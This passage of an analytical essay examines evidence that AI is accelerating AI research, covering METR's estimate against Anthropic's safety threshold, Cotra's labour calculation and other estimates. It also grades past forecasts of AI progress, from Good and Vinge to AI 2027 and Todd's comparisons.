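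Much of the interest in whether the figure is below two comes from Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that automation is a plausible cause. In its public risk report for August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2,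 so a policy that depends on the difference needs a safety margin.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out the researchers' speedup in three steps.

The first step separates software from hardware. Cotra measures capability by "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose that effective compute used to double three times a year, twice because of better software and once because of more chips. Progress at twice that pace means six doublings. If the chips still supply one, software has to supply five instead of two, so software progress has become 2.5 times as fast. In general,

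software speed-up = 1 + (m − 1)/s,

where m is the overall speed-up and s is the share of earlier progress that came from software. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

The second step separates labour from experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. In the standard Cobb–Douglas economic model she uses, the pace of software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour if compute stays on its old path. Making software progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much effective labour.

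Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the example above, software has gone through three extra doublings by the end of a year. The labour required was 6.25 times the original (2.5 squared) at the start. If each extra doubling raises that requirement by a tenth, it reaches about 8 times after a year, and if each raises it by a quarter, about 12 times. Cotra settles on roughly ten times and calls the figure very uncertain.

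The next table leaves out this last step. Its first row uses the example's values of m = 2, s = 2/3, and equal weight for labour and compute. Each later row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Software speed-up | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2.5 | 6.3 times |
| Software supplied half of earlier progress | 3 | 9 times |
| Software supplied all of it | 2 | 4 times |
| Overall progress is 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 | 2.6 times |
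| Overall progress is 2.8 times as fast | 3.7 | 13.7 times |
| AI caused only 80% of the doubling | 2.2 | 4.8 times |
| Labour has one-third of the weight | 2.5 | 15.6 times |
| Labour has two-thirds of the weight | 2.5 | 4 times |

Cotra is right that the labour figure must be higher than the headline figure as long as other inputs matter. But ten is only one value in a wide range, and using METR's estimate for all developers would give less than three.

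A tenfold speed-up in this sense achieves more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models, which is surprisingly close to her estimate.

Figures on code fit a tenfold speed-up less well. In a July 2026 note, METR asked what it would mean if Anthropic's researchers produced eight times as much code, of the same quality as before. If coding used to take half their time, the same kind of model gives an overall speed-up of √8, or about 2.8, from coding alone. To reach ten, AI would also have to make the rest of the job about 12.5 times faster, since √(8 × 12.5) = 10. The rest includes choosing experiments and interpreting their results, where AI seems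 weaker than it is at coding. So if the model is right, either coding has sped up a great deal since July or the true figure is well below ten. A fourfold speed-up would only require AI to double the speed of the rest of the job.

### Algorithms and computing power

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published evidence on two of Cotra's assumptions. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outsiders have usually overestimated the amount. This suggests that software's share of earlier progress was large, which lowers Cotra's result. If the share was 80%, doubling overall progress requires software to improve 2.25 times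 as fast, which takes about five times the labour.

But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If this means labour has only a third of the weight in finding better software, the same speed-up of 2.25 takes more than eleven times the labour. His two observations shift the estimate in opposite directions, and he doesn't give the figure for labour's weight needed to settle it.

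Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published the trend in his company's pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and developers reward success. Pachocki wanted companies to set common limits based partly on loss and to cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the data but objected that pretraining loss reflects none of what reinforcement learning adds.

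oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as having almost the same loss, though their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A company can therefore raise its AECI scores quickly by expanding reinforcement learning, even if the underlying model hardly improves.

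### One speed-up or two

Anthropic's acceleration may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which had benefited OpenAI a year earlier, rather than from AI assistance. In a comment written after METR's assessment, nostalgebraist separates the index by company. The comment is in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. The leading score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 because OpenAI sped up when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic had a similar speed-up only in late 2025 and has since taken the lead. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because the AI agents of 2024 were not good enough.

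If the industry had sped up twice, nostalgebraist argues, the leading score should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company doubled its pace once. This reading might also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer, because OpenAI's speed-up would already be part of the earlier rate. It is possible that the benefit from reinforcement learning was wearing off just as help from AI grew, leaving no visible change in pace, but so far only METR's redacted evidence could show this.

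Reinforcement learning may give only a temporary boost, because the compute it uses cannot keep growing faster than a company's total training compute. Suppose it uses 1% of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total grows threefold. Its share would rise to 3%, 11% and 37% in the next three years, and would have to exceed 100% in the fourth. *METR Time Horizons* therefore expected progress to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

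The combined growth rate of several companies can also rise when no single company's growth rate does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the combined revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, as 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts at 10 and triples every year while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year, their total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, so its annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 6.7-fold.

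The dispute over Anthropic's own record is partly about Mythos, a line of models it introduced in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out a single step up at Mythos with no other change in pace, which someone could still argue from the released models alone. Including the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

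*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a mixture of the two, with a jump at Mythos followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before, still fits the points quite well. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently become twice as fast. Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mentioned it, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that appears in the published text only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

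### Work without an answer key

All these estimates rest mainly on tasks that a computer can score, which are also the tasks best suited to reinforcement learning. METR's November update includes some tasks that are harder to score. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

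For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks that its employees do and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's staff standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to improve itself without supervision.

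OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against Epoch's standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the capabilities index. The index may therefore be a poor guide to how useful a model will be in research.

Progress on paid work has nevertheless been very fast. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

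These figures also illustrate Lewis's complaint about scales. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, while the failure rate fell by about two-fifths, from 97.5% to 58.7%. A freelancer competing with the agents would care more about the success rate, while a client who needs every project done properly would care more about the failure rate and would still have to check everything. On either scale, the improvement makes it hard to argue that AI has got better only at artificial tests.

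Epoch's test and the Remote Labor Index don't conflict, because a model can match a professional on two projects in five and still fall short of a demanding employer's standards on every task in a small set. Epoch's result is more relevant to the feedback loop because it concerns researchers' work, and a model that ignores the key findings of its own research would be of little help to Anthropic either. But the test covers only one point in time, and nobody knows how the models of 2024 would have scored on the same tasks, though it would be surprising if they had done better.

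### A steeper trend

The public record shows AI progress speeding up, but nothing close to the discontinuities AI Impacts looked for, in which at least ten years of progress arrive in one step. Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate in the year to October 2026, which put it about eleven months ahead of its earlier trend. That gain came from a series of models, so even if Mythos was a real jump, it can account for only part of it.

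Two steeper stretches in succession could be the start of faster-than-exponential growth, or they could come from two companies adopting the same method at different times. METR fitted curves to the time horizons of models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fit much better than a hyperbola. The disputed acceleration came later, so that result doesn't settle the question.

Comparing companies would help most. OpenAI's researchers also use strong internal models. If AI assistance doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's progress should by now have sped up again, beyond its 2024 speed-up, but if nostalgebraist is right, it should not have. Testing this requires scores for OpenAI's unreleased models and the date its staff began using each one.

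Anthropic's own scores will also become more informative. On dprkay's graph, AECI is rising by about 29 points a year. That rate should hold steady or fall if the benefit from reinforcement learning was a one-off, but it should increase as each new model is used in the research if AI is increasingly speeding up its own development. If the rate doubled again, AECI would be almost 15 points higher after six months than on the present trend, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet.

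Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations lasting access to its internal data. The share of research done by AI would be the most useful measure here, provided that companies report it alongside the pace of progress. If that share rose from half to nearly all over a year and AECI kept climbing at 29 points, the feedback loop would be weaker than Cotra's calculation suggests.

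## How well forecasts of AI have done

The unpredictability claim is about the world after the singularity, and nobody can score forecasts of that world yet. But people have been forecasting progress toward the singularity for sixty years. If the prediction horizon is shrinking, those forecasts should be getting worse.

### Good's and Vinge's dates

In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century", but nobody did. He allowed a substantial chance of a later date, so one miss doesn't discredit his judgement. Still, he is already off by a quarter of a century, and his earlier guess of 1978 is off by nearly half a century.

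Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, and he gave dates so that he couldn't keep postponing his own. The first half of his forecast was right, since no machine had overtaken us by 2005. The second half can't be proved wrong until after 2030. A 25-year window is easier to hit than a single date, but Vinge chose it when the best AI systems could do very little, and it still looks reasonable.

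### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of published numerical forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The forecasts came from superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), the general public, AI experts, the heads of AI companies and Todd himself. He did not use a single scoring formula. Many of the numbers came from a forecasting panel he had joined in August 2025.

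Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests adjusting their forecasts because what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
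| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

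Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they came close to that level more than three years early.

Scoring these forecasts in October makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low before then but can't prove too high until the year ends. The benchmark forecasts in the table have already proved too low, but some forecasts that are still open may prove too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be one of these.

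The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about AI progress. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. The researchers had expected this one mathematical result 24 years after the end of Vinge's window for *superhuman* intelligence. Todd did little better, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

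Todd blames his benchmark errors on two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated percentage points as equal steps, though going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark may take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

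### The tournament of 2022

Forecasters also underestimated AI before the 18 months that Todd discusses. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. For the AI questions, it gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts had assigned to the actual outcomes.

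| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four events were not independent, because better language models raised the chance of all of them. The superforecasters therefore made something closer to one large mistake than four, and the chance of all four happening can't be found by multiplying their probabilities, which would give about one in 32,000.

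In the same tournament, both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in two climate technologies. Their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air in 2024 were 32 and 60 times too high, respectively. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. A general rule such as "technology moves faster than people think" would have improved their AI forecasts but made their climate technology forecasts worse.

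Individual forecasters also failed to beat two rules that require no judgement, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the recent trend continues. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the rule that the trend continues. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes this to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. Still, the result counts against the view that Kurzweil's habit of extending curves is naive.

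People's accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about risks over the rest of the century, so we can't yet tell whose long-range forecasts to trust from how well they predict next year's benchmarks.

### One scenario and its revisions

The AI Futures Project has forecast AI progress in more detail than anyone else and has published grades for its forecasts. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In the scenario, AI agents are impressive but unreliable in mid-2025, coding automation arrives in early 2026, and China has begun to pool its AI projects by mid-2026. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The scenario was close to what its writers thought was the single most likely course of events, with dates earlier than the middle of their range.

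*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had company valuations reaching $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so its valuation rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%.

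Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% when more data came in by July. The grade depends considerably on the averaging method. Counting every prediction separately, instead of grouping them by category, already gave a mean of 75% in February. The grade also depends on which forecast is used, because the scenario's published graph of time horizons contained an error. AI was progressing at 1.04 times the pace implied by the project's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph.

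The project's expected dates first moved later and then came back.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario reaches superintelligence in 2027 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

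An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast this milestone sooner than before, partly because time horizons were growing faster than expected. But Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new doubling time of four months, which is about a third of the change in his date.

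In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date, and became somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive of the project's August forecasts, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the probability of such a speed-up by November was under 4%. The whole team now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts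 at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Most of the simple extrapolations behind this revision give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the old model again and keeping only the runs in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate. This method is doubtful when the model's forecast has just proved badly wrong. The runs it keeps have unusual settings, and if the model failed because it left something out, changing the settings would not fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions.

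### Behind schedule and five months ahead

In August the project estimated that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November it calculated that the amount by which AI speeds up AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true, because the August estimate averages many quantities, including benchmark scores, valuations, computing power and public attention, while the November figure measures only one.

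The grading was also harsh on that quantity. After the scenario came out, METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and the forecasters later lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. The AI Futures Project replied that this arguably made the grade unfair. Suppose the scenario has the speed-up from AI growing from 20% to 40% over a year, while the real speed-up grows from nothing to 20%. Both grow by the same amount, but the real speed-up ends the year where the scenario's began, so it seems to have made no progress.

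Much of the speed-up may also have come after the data used for the August grade. One of the November calculations assumes a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. METR also had inside access, while the grade relied mostly on what companies had made public.

AI may have become useful to researchers at a lower level of ability than forecasters expected. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that the speed-up was much larger than he had realised, and suggested that AI might be helping more with coding than expected or doing better at research itself. The Redwood Research post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check seems to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, whereas its author had expected it to be about four times as long.

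Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI caused so much of the acceleration. METR did not rule out a larger role for the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. If that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone could have made overall progress about 1.24 times as fast. He thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers are getting more done has a strong reason to give them more computers.

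He also finds the staff's reports of a twelvefold speed-up implausible. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was giving up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI's question compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already helping, so the answer understates AI's total contribution. The true speed-up probably lies between these extremes, and if it is near the lower one, most of the five-month lead disappears.

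### Which kinds of forecast failed

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people on how AI would advance in 2025, before most of the year had passed. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less representative because it picks the loudest public predictions. Of the five predictions it had settled by August 2026, four were too early.

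| Type of forecast | Too low or too late | About right | Too high or too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Cybersecurity tasks in 2025 (62% against 82%); both benchmarks in Todd's comparison | FrontierMath in 2025 (40% against 40.7%); machine-learning research tasks in 2025 (1.1 against 1.13) | SWE-bench Verified in 2025 (88% against 81%) |
| Revenue | Three leading companies in 2025 ($16 billion against $30.4 billion) | OpenAI in 2025, in *AI 2027* | Possibly Todd's figure for 2026 |
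| Dates of milestones | Olympiad gold; a Millennium Prize problem | | Radiologists obsolete by 2021; AI writing 90% of code by 2025; AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 |
| Social effects | Share of work tasks done with AI | Little effect so far on GDP and jobs | Americans who call technology the country's top problem (2% against 0.6%) |

The 421 forecasters did well on benchmarks. Their FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, so the score was foreseeable, even though Todd, forecasting several months later, gave a lower figure for the end of *2026*. But they underestimated revenue by nearly half. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, which explains only part of the error. If they had tripled the correct starting figure, they would have reached $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. *AI 2027* was about right for 2025 but then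 also underestimated revenue. In its scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Forecasters have done worst at predicting when AI would reach particular milestones, with large errors in both directions. Most of the milestones that came earlier than forecast were ones that AI could reach alone and that people could check, such as a proof. Several that came late required people to change how they worked. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists depended on hospitals making such changes, and Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 depended on employers making them.

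Forecasting is another area where AI reached a milestone early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that when asked when AI would match the best human forecasters, the statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on its test, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville had written a year earlier that AI still couldn't compete with the best people. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) points out that people who simply extrapolated the trends had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

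Forecasts about public attention and politics overestimated change, whereas forecasts of capability underestimated it. The survey's forecasters expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. Public attention was also the largest numerical error that the August review found in *AI 2027*, and the review found no sign that China had pooled its AI projects. Forecasters were right that the economy as a whole would hardly change, but this deserves little credit, since assuming no change is usually safe over a year or two. The economy will become harder to forecast if AI continues to progress at its present pace.

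### A bias or a limit

Forecasts of AI capability and revenue have mostly missed in the same direction. If they were worthless, they should have missed on both sides about equally often. Consistent errors are also better than random ones because people who know about them can correct for them, as they can with a clock that is always ten minutes slow.

Revenue in 2025 was 1.9 times the survey's median forecast. If the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion for the end of 2026 is too low by the same factor, the actual figure will be $171 billion. This adjustment is crude, since the two forecasts came from different people and covered slightly different companies, but the result will be known within weeks.

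The recent misses are weaker evidence of a stable bias than their number suggests, though, because they have much the same cause. AI began to improve faster in 2024 and kept up that pace, so the eighteen months of fast progress are closer to one test of the forecasters than to dozens. If AI had returned to the old trend, which seemed quite possible in early 2025, many of the same forecasters would have looked sensible and the enthusiasts foolish.

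It is also hard to know in advance what the correction should be. FrontierMath scores went from 2% around the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later. Expressed as odds, the score rose 34-fold, from 1:49 to about 2:3. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, the score would have been 91% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI's o3 had already reached 24% around the time of the survey, and someone who measured the year's growth from that score would have predicted 55%. Both predictions were closer than Todd's 32%, but nobody could have been sure beforehand which method to prefer.

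Forecasters who leaned the other way have been wrong too. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, but by February 2026 her forecast of a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of that year already looked too low.

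A well-calibrated forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict, because a forecaster who expects to bring a date forward later should do so now. Predictable revisions therefore suggest an uncorrected bias. The AI Futures Project's dates moved back by more than two years and then forward again, which looks more like noise than a steady bias. Mowshowitz thinks many people who revised their views in November should have done so months earlier, since the companies had been describing their own pace all along. If he is right, those people had a bias they could have corrected sooner. Tadepalli, however, considers the same revisions too fast and "suspiciously asymmetric".

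Some of the uncertainty comes from forecasters not knowing how much AI is helping today. In the simplest model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the extra speed that AI gives programmers doubles at regular intervals until they work 20 times as fast, which Kokotajlo takes to be the level of an automated coder. Different starting points give the following dates.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the extra speed | Automated coder arrives |
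|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff survey) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 times (roughly his lower limit) | 5 months | April 2030 |

Companies could remove much of this three-year spread by measuring their own programmers, but other gaps will be harder to close. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the project's November model in which AI is slow to learn which results have real value, because this is hard to check. This change moves the forecast arrival of AI better than top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. Measuring programmers would not settle which date is right, because the difference depends on a skill that AI has yet to show.

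### A record that could settle it

To tell whether forecasting errors come from a correctable bias or a limit on prediction, the same panel would have to answer the same kinds of questions every year, a year ahead. Researchers would use past errors to correct the forecasts, then publish the corrected versions before the results came in. If the corrected forecasts for 2027, 2028 and 2029 were all close, the original errors came from bias. If they missed by a factor of two, then four, then eight, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the prediction horizon would be shrinking. AI systems should also make forecasts. Matching superforecasters on general questions doesn't guarantee that they can predict AI progress well, since superforecasters have been among the worst at it.

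Such a panel would soon run out of questions. FrontierMath scores are already at 94%, which leaves little room to measure further progress, and a replacement benchmark would have no record from which to calculate a correction. Revenue and time horizons are better subjects because they have no ceiling, though measuring time horizons depends on METR continuing to find long enough tasks.

Several forecasts can be checked in the meantime. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats as unlikely. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher by the end of that year, but only if nobody deliberately slows down, and the same forecasters are urging companies to slow down. If companies do, the forecast can't be fairly tested. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, which is also the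 last year in Vinge's predicted range. One of them is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

These forecasts are about how capable AI will be, so they only indirectly test the claim that we can't predict what greater minds will do. Mathematicians could now test it more directly by writing down, before an AI system attempts a list of open problems, which ones they expect it to solve and by what method. If Yudkowsky was right about chess, then as the systems improve, the mathematicians should get better at predicting which problems are solved and worse at predicting the methods. If they get worse at both, that will be the first real evidence for Vinge's pessimism.
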